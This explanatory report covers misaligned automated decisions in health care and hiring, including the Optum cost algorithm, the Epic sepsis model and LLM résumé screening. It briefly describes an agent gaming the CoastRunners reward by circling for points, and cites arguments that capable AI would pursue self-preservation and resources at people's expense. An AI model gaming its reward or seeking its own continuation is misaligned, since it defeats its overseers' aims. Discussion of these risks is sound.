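# Alignment problems in automated decisions about people: hiring, lending, insurance, healthcare and education

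## What are automated decision systems, and when is one misaligned?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person, called the decision subject. Employers use such systems to choose whom to interview, banks to decide who gets a loan, insurers to approve or query treatment, hospitals to identify patients at risk, and schools to mark work or flag pupils who may drop out. Simple or complex, all such software needs a specification, which states what the system should achieve in a form a computer can use. Alignment, in the broadest sense, is the match between what a system is built to achieve and what people want from it. Much of the difficulty lies in writing the specification, because a computer cannot simply look up who is "a good employee" or "a patient who needs help".

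### Rules, scores and language models

Fixed rules are the oldest type of system. Someone writes down a condition and what happens when it is met. For example, a bank might refuse any loan whose repayments would exceed 40% of the borrower's income. The rule may be harsh or foolish, but anyone who reads it can see what it does, and it stays the same until someone changes it.

To build a statistical score, a developer collects records of people whose outcomes are already known, such as borrowers who did or did not repay, and fits a formula that relates the outcome to facts available when they applied. The formula then gives each new applicant a number, usually an estimated probability. How much each fact counts, such as a long stay at one address, is determined by the fitting, but people choose which outcome to predict (the system's target) and which records to predict it from.

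A large language model (LLM) is trained on a large amount of text and takes instructions in words. A recruiter can paste in a résumé and ask for a score out of ten for customer-service work, without needing a statistician or the firm's own past records. The standard behind the score is largely hidden, because the recruiter provides only a phrase and the rest comes from the model's training. A small change in the wording can also change the score.

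In practice the types mix. An LLM may read a letter and fill in a field, a score may use that field, and a rule may turn the score into a refusal.

### How common they are

How common these systems are depends heavily on what one counts. The most detailed figures come from US health insurance, where sixteen states sent a questionnaire to mostly large insurers in October 2024. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the state regulators' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), covers the 93 companies that answered, 84% of which used AI or machine learning somewhere in their operations.

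Figures for AI adoption among insurers include many different uses, at different stages. Prior authorisation is the step at which an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Among companies selling individual cover, 68% were using, planning or exploring AI to review these requests for approval, and 12% to review them for denial. Systems were already in production at 29 of 76 companies for approvals and 4 of 76 for denials. The companies also estimated what share of their algorithms act with no human intervention, and 54 of 84 answers were zero. These are the companies' own reports to their regulators. The survey excluded scorecards that turn a person's characteristics into a decision by fixed rule, so it misses much of the oldest type of system. In testimony to the New York State Assembly, NAIC put adoption or planned adoption at about 92% of health insurers and 88% of auto insurers.

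In the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey, 71% of nonfederal US hospitals reported using predictive AI with the electronic health record, most commonly to estimate risks for inpatients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports from the same survey that 31.5% had generative AI, which includes LLMs, in the record. Hospitals can use generative AI for paperwork that doesn't involve decisions about patients.

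European supervisors describe how banks use AI in lending rather than how many banks use it. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) lists creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring of individuals among banks' uses of AI. Supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) found that banks were adding AI to their traditional models for loan decisions. These banks still score credit statistically, and none reported using generative AI for it, for reasons that included cost, development time and trustworthiness.

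The education figures come from a 2024 survey of teachers by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports that around one in three had used AI in their work. A quarter of those had used it to review data on students' participation or performance. OECD analysts writing about the same survey reported that a quarter of the teachers who used AI had used it to assess or mark work, and thought that use had probably grown since. Each purpose therefore accounts for roughly one teacher in twelve. A survey of teachers cannot show which systems a school authority runs centrally.

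The figures for hiring are the weakest. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers by MyPerfectResume, a company that sells a résumé-writing tool, so the 73% figure is a rough indication. An OECD employer survey is a better source, but it covers a related topic: software that instructs, monitors or evaluates people already in work. In that survey, 90% of US managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

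### From purpose to action

*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) recommends mapping an institution's "decision pipeline", the connected points at which it decides something about people. Each point has its own sequence of steps, from a goal through the target, the recorded label, the inputs, the score and the threshold to a decision, sometimes with human review at the end. An invented call centre illustrates what is lost between the goal and the decision.

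The centre has 1,000 applicants. It wants to hire people who solve callers' problems, keep their temper, help their colleagues and do not leave as soon as they finish training. A computer cannot use that goal directly, so the centre picks a target, which is whether a person will stay twelve months. This target is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the centre wants. It is a reasonable choice because turnover is expensive. But it leaves out the other three qualities, so a rude employee who stays because they have no other job offers counts as a success.

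The files don't contain the target either, so the developer creates a label from the start and end dates in payroll. The label is 1 if the dates are at least a year apart and 0 if they are closer. An excellent employee gets a 0 if she moved to another branch in month ten and got a new payroll number, or if she left within a year because her shifts ended after the last bus. A poor employee whose manager kept putting off the dismissal can get a 1. People the centre turned away in earlier years have no label.

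Real systems have the same gap, including a health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from criminal justice. Developers often train tools meant to predict reoffending on records of re-arrest, and arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates. Such a model can predict arrests accurately and still be quite inaccurate about crime. Coston and colleagues call a measure valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. "Stayed twelve months" looks plausible on its face, but they consider that a very weak requirement. A stronger check compares the score with a different, later outcome. They describe a child-welfare tool that estimated the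 risk of removal from home, and children it scored as higher risk were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. The call centre could similarly compare its scores with callers' ratings.

The inputs come from the application form: previous jobs, the length of each, an address and the hours the person can work. The form doesn't record patience, or who the new employee's supervisor will be and which shifts they will get. The supervisor and shifts may have more to do with whether they stay. Distance from home will probably improve the prediction, but using it also brings the applicant's neighbourhood into the decision.

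The developer fits the formula, and each applicant gets a score. A score of 0.7 means that about 70 in 100 past employees with similar records stayed the year. The score describes that group under the wages and shifts of the past few years, and it leaves out anything particular to the applicant that isn't on the form.

The centre then interviews the top tenth, because it has time for 100 interviews. The threshold therefore depends on the interviewers' available time rather than on a judgment about how good an applicant must be, so the same person could pass in a quiet month and fail in a busy one.

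Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 applicants would stay a year if hired, and that the top 100 include 80 of them. The score predicts well who will stay, since a random choice of 100 applicants would include only about 50. But 420 of the 900 people turned down would also have stayed.

Now suppose that half of the applicants who would stay are good with callers, and so are half of those who would leave. About 50 of the 100 interviewees will then be good with callers, the same as with a lottery. The centre still gains something, because about 40 of the 100 will both stay and be good with callers, compared with 25 under a lottery. But people who are good with callers may get better offers and leave early. If 30% of those who stay and 70% of those who leave are good with callers, only 38 of the 100 applicants with the highest scores will be good with callers, compared with 50 under a lottery.

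Human review comes last. A recruiter reads the 100 applications and can drop a bad candidate, but she cannot reconsider the other 900, which she never sees. Improving one part of the process also does not guarantee a better final decision, because reviewers do not always follow a score. Osoba and colleagues discuss a child-welfare service whose caseworkers overrode a new risk tool more often than was justified, although the tool was more accurate than the existing practice. The reason was still under investigation.

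An LLM shortens this chain. If the recruiter asks it for a score out of ten, the instruction replaces both the target and the label. This avoids the crude payroll label, but it also leaves critics no column of data to compare with the goal.

### Whose wants count

The developer builds the system and the deployer uses it on people. They are often different firms. In the NAIC survey, only 8 of the 78 insurers already using AI said they developed it entirely in-house. A firm that sells hiring software wants a product that suits many clients, and retention is a convenient measure because every client has payroll records. The call centre, as deployer, wants cheaper hiring, although its floor managers may care more about satisfied callers. The applicant wants the job, or at least a fair hearing and a reason if rejected. The regulator wants the centre to obey the law, including disparate impact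 law, which covers neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification.

These wants can conflict even when everyone behaves decently. Removing the address from the inputs may help applicants from distant neighbourhoods but leave the centre with a somewhat less accurate system. Giving reasons for each refusal lets applicants contest mistakes, but also lets them learn what to write next time. Osoba and colleagues note that a regulator might want both fairness and privacy, yet a model may need more data about a minority group to treat it fairly, and collecting that data puts the group's privacy at greater risk. They doubt that each application has one controlling value to be discovered, and add that even if it did, the parties might not agree on it.

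### Two tests of alignment

Whether a system is aligned therefore depends on whom it is meant to be aligned with. A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its designer or operator wants, even if it fails. An assistant who misreads the timetable and books the wrong train is still trying to do what his employer wants. "Trying" is an awkward word for a formula, but the nearest equivalent for a statistical score is the quantity that the developer fitted it to predict. On that reading, the call centre's score is intent-aligned if the centre only wanted people who stay, but not if it wanted good employees.

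Social value alignment is a broader test, which requires the system's effects to be acceptable to the wider society, including decision subjects. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue for it because most technical work on alignment considers one person and one machine. An operator's instructions, intentions and preferences may be misinformed, irrational or unethical, so satisfying the operator does little to show that a system is acceptable to anyone else. Gabriel and Ghazavi want systems to embody principles that the people affected widely endorse. Coston and colleagues define value alignment in a similar way but put validity first, which seems right because it is very hard to tell whose values a score serves if it does not measure what its makers think it measures.

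A system can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the centre wants staff who will not quit however bad the conditions, so the score picks out people with few alternatives. The operator gets what it asked for, but applicants and the public may well object. Now suppose a fault in the data makes the score rank people by the order in which they applied. The system fails the operator, which wanted skilled staff, but many applicants would accept order of application as a fair way to share out interviews.

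### Goodhart's law

Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Staying twelve months may have been a fair sign of a good employee before anyone acted on it. If branch managers' bonuses come to depend on it, some will keep poor staff until just after the twelve months are up. Applicants who hear about the measure will write that they are looking for a long-term position.

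Selecting people by score causes some of the harm even when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a score S is the sum of the quality the centre wants, Q, and an irrelevant part, N, each measured from its average. If Q and N are independent and follow bell curves, the expected quality of someone with score S is S × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(N)), where "var" is the variance, a measure of spread. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so applicants who score two points above average are, on average, one point above average on quality, and those who score four points above are two points above on quality. The highest scorers still have the highest expected quality, but the average gap between score and quality grows as the centre becomes more selective.

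Software that searches for ways to raise a number can widen the gap. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe an AI agent that researchers trained to maximise its points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles, hitting obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. They also explain that designers keep using proxies because proper evaluation takes time and attention, so it is tempting to judge a cleaning robot by the visible dirt and not look under the furniture. The call centre uses payroll dates for much the same reason.

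### Long-term alignment concerns

Long-term alignment concerns are worries that much more capable AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend, with severe or irreversible results. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe two claims behind these concerns. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a very intelligent system won't necessarily have good goals. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both argue that a system with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources, even at people's expense.

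## How can an accurate health algorithm choose the wrong patients?

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra primary care appointments and dedicated nurses to coordinate their care. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. Developers usually assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, so they try to predict who will need a lot of care next year. One widely used product accurately predicted what each patient would cost, but it ranked healthier White patients level with sicker Black patients.

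### Sicker patients at the same score

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access that outside researchers rarely get to the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and to what later happened to the patients. A news story in the AI Incident Database names Optum as the developer. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

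The sample came from the primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All had insurance. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the patient would benefit.

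At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Test results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, which earlier research links to a 7.6% difference in death rates.

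To estimate how many places were affected, the researchers simulated a series of swaps. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

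### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the median score, that spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore roughly calibrated across the two groups for cost, meaning that patients with the same score had about the same average cost in each group, but it was not calibrated for illness.

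Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. For the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year.

Suppose a programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000 a year, and its software predicts every patient's cost to the dollar. If patients in group A cost $1,000 a year per unit of illness and patients in group B cost $700, a patient in group A gets in at illness level 7, but a patient in group B has to reach level 10. Someone in group B at level 9 costs $6,300 and stays out, while a healthier person in group A gets a place. In general, a threshold of T dollars admits patients at illness level T/k, where k is their group's annual cost per unit of illness. The group with lower spending therefore has to be sicker to qualify, however accurate the cost predictions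 are.

Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several reasons why spending might differ among insured people. Poorer patients may live far from a clinic, lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Relations with doctors may matter too. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Compared with White patients, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

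### Why removing race from the inputs does not help

The developer had already excluded race from the inputs, but this made little difference. In the example, leaving out the group does solve the problem if the software's only input is how ill each person is, although it makes the cost predictions less accurate. The software then cannot distinguish A from B, so it predicts the average cost, which is $850 per unit of illness if the groups are equally large at every level. It therefore admits everyone with an illness level of about 8.2 or higher.

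But real software has no direct measure of illness. The hospital's product used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, and these claims reflect lower spending on a group. The group B patient with illness 9 had bills of $6,300 last year. If nothing changes, the best prediction for next year is also $6,300, whether or not the software's data includes the patient's group. Removing last year's bills as well as the group label would only partly help, because a formula fitted to predict cost will use any remaining procedure or prescription that helps predict it.

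### Retraining on another label

Obermeyer and colleagues kept race out of the inputs and changed the label. They trained three new predictors in the same way on two thirds of their data and tested them on the other third. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Label used in training | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
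|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group but changed the other columns much less. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have seen little reason to prefer one label over another, and might well have chosen cost because insurers already record it carefully.

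The 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, and it swapped patients until the gap at the margin was gone. The retrained predictor had to work from the previous year's claims. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a new label could achieve in practice, while the 46.5% describes the size of the disparity.

What the algorithm should predict also depends on the programme's purpose. Cost made some sense as a target because the programme existed partly to save money. Avoidable cost fits a programme that aims to prevent emergencies, and the number of chronic conditions fits one that aims to help the sickest. Data cannot settle which aim should come first, and the same is true of the competing aims in allocating donor organs.

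### Medical records measure contact with care

Two of the same researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), had already argued in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure both the outcome and the inputs imperfectly, so a model trained on them can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

A stroke, for example, appears in the records only if someone notices the symptoms, the patient reaches a hospital, and a doctor orders a scan and interprets it correctly. A man who stays home during a mild stroke is counted in the data as not having had one. The algorithm's inputs also depend on how much care people get. A long list of past diagnoses may belong to a very sick person, or to a fairly healthy one who sees doctors often.

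This also affects the improved label in the 2019 study, because a count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed ones. In the hospital's data, Black patients had more active illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31 against 4.94). If fewer visits meant more missed diagnoses, the true difference in illness was larger than 4.8 against 3.8. Blood tests are a partial check, since only patients whose doctors ordered them have results. Coston and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that a second measure used to check the first may have similar limitations.

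### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to warn staff about patients at risk. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested this first version on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's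 own documentation and related reports. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Patients whom the model flagged but clinicians had missed, for whom a warning matters most, made up just 7% of all sepsis cases. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, according to a summary by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute.

The disagreement was partly about which patients to label as having sepsis. The Michigan researchers used criteria from two federal health agencies, while Epic's definition used treatment and billing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone give an imprecise definition that means little to patients or hospitals. A later test by Cull and colleagues, which also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, gave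 an AUC of 0.83. That test took place elsewhere, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic prescriptions. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model may partly be detecting the doctor's suspicion. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before treatment began, the AUC of the first version fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

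Epic released a second version in 2022, which replaced a fixed-weight formula with a more flexible model that health systems can retrain on their own patients. The new version also uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, which requires evidence of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection.

The second version of the sepsis model is clearly better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The second version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, while the first, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system.

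The label still depends on what clinicians do. The researchers counted an infection in the hospital records as suspected only if staff had ordered a culture, a laboratory test for microbes, and had given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis. If the software correctly flags that patient, the evaluation counts the flag as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study left out untreated cases, and nobody can count them from the same records.

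Alerts can also affect the label. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and the patient then meets part of the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which suggests the effect was not large. But all four had already used the first version for alerts, so the comparison cannot show what happened when alerts were first introduced.

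Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, and compared its scores with three standard definitions:

| Definition of sepsis | Usual purpose | Cases | AUC |
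|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

The broadest definition gives more than twice as many cases as the narrowest, with the same patients and software. A hospital could honestly report any of the three AUC figures. The ranking also depends on the measure. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, compared with 6.8% under SEP-1.

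The results on early warning are encouraging but mixed. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before staff ordered cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. A separate measure of precision rose in that second analysis, so the lower AUC does not by itself show that the model did worse.

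Dutta and colleagues also point to newer sepsis models that use LLMs to extract information from doctors' and nurses' notes, such as a suspicion of infection. The notes may improve prediction, but a written suspicion reflects a clinician's judgement, as did the antibiotic prescriptions in Epic's first version. These models therefore need the same test of whether they give warning before staff have begun to act.

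The benefit to patients is less certain. Neither of the 2026 studies measured deaths prevented. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after alerts based on Epic's model were introduced. But they identified the patients from billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that staff who were more alert to sepsis may have recorded more of the mild cases, which alone would lower the death rate among recorded cases.

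### Is a bad label easier to repair than a biased clinician?

Defenders of these systems can answer that human decisions are also flawed, and that a label is easier to change than a doctor's habits. Obermeyer and colleagues offer good evidence that changing the label can reduce bias. They took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. With the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

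Clinicians had corrected much less. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so these figures do not isolate doctors' judgement, but they give little reason to expect doctors to correct a bad score unaided.

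Doctors' own errors can also be hard to correct. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) found that doctors tested some patients for a heart attack unnecessarily and failed to test others who needed it. Financial incentives cannot easily explain both errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain, so changing how hospitals pay for tests would not be enough.

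The time it takes to find and replace the label weakens the case for it. Obermeyer and colleagues needed data that most developers keep private. The sepsis model had been out for three years by the time of the Michigan test, and Epic released the second version the following year. A correction reaches patients only when their hospital installs it, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues.

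Fixing the algorithm also requires a better measure, and often the only one available comes from clinicians. Obermeyer (2023) criticises the common practice of training medical AI on human labels, such as doctors' readings of eye photographs, because the software learns to automate human judgement and may spread doctors' errors more widely. He proposes predicting test results instead. For heart attacks, the label could be whether an examination of the coronary arteries finds a blockage.

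But doctors do not test 98% to 99% of patients, according to Obermeyer, so there are no results to learn from for those patients. If doctors on some hospital shifts test more than on others for reasons unrelated to the patients, researchers can compare similar people who arrived at different times and estimate what doctors missed on the shifts with less testing. This takes far more work than replacing one column of data with another.

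The reply is therefore convincing for the care-management programme, where the records already contained a more suitable measure and the manufacturer was willing to use it. It is much less convincing for sepsis or heart attacks, where the clinician's decision to test or treat determines whether a patient gets a label.

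## Do hiring systems pick better candidates and treat groups alike?

Amazon began building software to score résumés in 2014 and had abandoned it by early 2017. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had trained the software on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. It learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and résumés from graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon removed the effect of those terms but could not be sure that other terms would not have the same effect. Reuters also reported that the software often recommended people who were not qualified for the job.

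The tool therefore neither reliably found the better candidate nor treated groups alike. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. A lottery treats groups alike but does nothing to find better candidates. A score that ranks men and women accurately within each group, then takes a point off every woman, finds the strongest people in each group but is still unfair to women.

### What screening software does now

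Workday, a US company, sells software for personnel, payroll and purchasing to more than 11,500 organisations. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and tells the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two others. Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch searches past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters. Each employer chooses which features to switch on.

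A skills comparison measures how closely an application matches a job posting, so its usefulness depends heavily on how well the posting describes the job. It does not need records of how past employees performed.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies screen résumés with a general-purpose LLM that nobody has adapted to the task, although business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to find. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), describes interviews in which applicants submit answers online without meeting anyone, and algorithms assess those answers.

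An applicant's chances can change when a firm redesigns its screening software, even if it keeps the same model. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared two ways of screening 600 constructed pairs of a résumé and a job. In the first, an LLM decided in response to a single request, and in the second, two LLM agents representing the employer and the candidate exchanged evidence before deciding. With GPT-5.5, 33.3% of applications advanced under the single request and 39.3% under the two-agent procedure. Among 191 borderline pairs, the shares were 4.5% and 26.2%. The two-agent procedure also rejected some applications that the single request had passed, so it was not simply more lenient.

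### Can a model tell which résumé is stronger?

Testing whether software finds the better candidate is hard because nobody knows which of two real applicants would have done the job better. Earlier researchers compared LLMs' choices with recruiters' ratings or with past hires, but recruiters make mistakes and have biases. Castleman and colleagues instead constructed résumés whose correct ranking they knew in advance.

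The researchers took 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse, a recruitment platform, and used LLMs to divide each one into required and preferred qualifications. An LLM then wrote a base résumé with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. The researchers created weaker candidates by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger ones by adding one to three preferred qualifications. For equal pairs, they reworded the base résumé without changing the qualifications and gave each version a different signal of race and gender. Some signals were names, and others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for one group.

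One candidate is stronger than another if they have every listed qualification the other has and at least one more. Two candidates are equal if they have the same listed qualifications. If a job asks for Python, SQL and a degree, someone with all three is stronger than someone with only Python and a degree. The definition doesn't rank a graduate without SQL against an SQL expert without a degree, so the test leaves such pairs out, although recruiters face them all the time.

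Each model saw two résumés and could pick one or decline to choose. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picked the stronger résumé. The résumés in equal pairs differed only in things that should not matter, and discriminant validity is the share of those pairs in which the model declined to choose. The two middle columns of the table cover all the jobs, and a range means that scores differed between résumés from Claude and those from Gemini. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

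| Model | Picked the stronger résumé, one qualification apart | Picked the stronger résumé, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
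| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

The two measures have to be read together, because a model that always declined to choose would score 100% on equal pairs and zero on unequal ones. Llama 3.3 70B tended to decline, and 94% of its errors on unequal pairs were refusals to choose. Llama 3.1 8B instead nearly always picked someone, and 65% of its errors were choices of the weaker candidate.

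Error rates make the best models look worse than they were. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on about 4% of unequal pairs, but it chose the weaker résumé in only 7% of those errors, or roughly 3 pairs out of 1,000. In the other errors, it chose neither candidate. If an employer sends undecided cases to a recruiter, most of these errors only take up some of the recruiter's time. They matter more in a system that must produce a ranked list, because it cannot leave a pair undecided.

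Criterion validity was on average 9 percentage points lower on real, anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum, and Castleman and colleagues advise treating their scores as optimistic. But larger and newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study date from 2025, so current models may well score higher on the same test.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can check a résumé against a posting, not that the person with more of the listed qualifications does the job better. The call centre from the earlier example could add "patient with callers" to its posting, but applicants, or an LLM writing for them, can put that on a résumé whether or not it is true.

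### When AI interviews and people decide

A field experiment can get closer to measuring job performance because it follows real applicants after they are hired. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports one with about 70,000 applicants. It tested AI as an interviewer, while human recruiters made every hiring decision.

Their partner was PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large companies. After an initial screening, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports 67,056 eligible applications. Of these, 53,660 went directly to a human or an AI interviewer, and the main results compare those two groups. The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and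 told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) reported in the first version of their paper that 9.73% of applicants with an AI interviewer received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those with a human interviewer. That is a 12% increase, or about one more offer for every hundred applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month.

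The evidence is fairly good that recruiters made at least equally good choices after AI interviews, even though they made more offers. Lower standards should have made the extra hires more likely to drop out, but among people who accepted an offer, those with an AI interviewer were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. The 2026 version adds that the productivity of hired workers did not decline.

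The cause of the improvement is less clear. Jabarian and Henkel think the voice agent ran more consistent interviews and drew out more relevant information. But the difference in coverage was small, with 42% of AI interviews counted as comprehensive compared with 39% of human ones. Recruiters also gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test when an AI had asked the questions, which could account for some of the improvement. In addition, recruiters judged only human interviews they had conducted themselves, whereas they had taken no part in the AI interviews they judged. A trial in which recruiters also reviewed one another's interviews would help to separate these explanations.

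A month is also a short time, and all the jobs were of one type. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the partner firm after the study ended. The firm had no role in the analysis, and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

Applicants did not seem to mind the AI interviewer much. Of those who had a choice, 78% chose it, although 5% of applicants interviewed by the AI ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to a machine. The AI had technical problems in 7% of cases. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. Such reports are a weak measure of unequal treatment because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the firm treated anyone else.

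### Name-swap audits

A name-swap audit avoids that problem by submitting identical applications under names that signal different groups and comparing the decisions. Because only the name differs, a consistent difference in decisions must come from the name. Economists developed the method to study employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that when they sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, those with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

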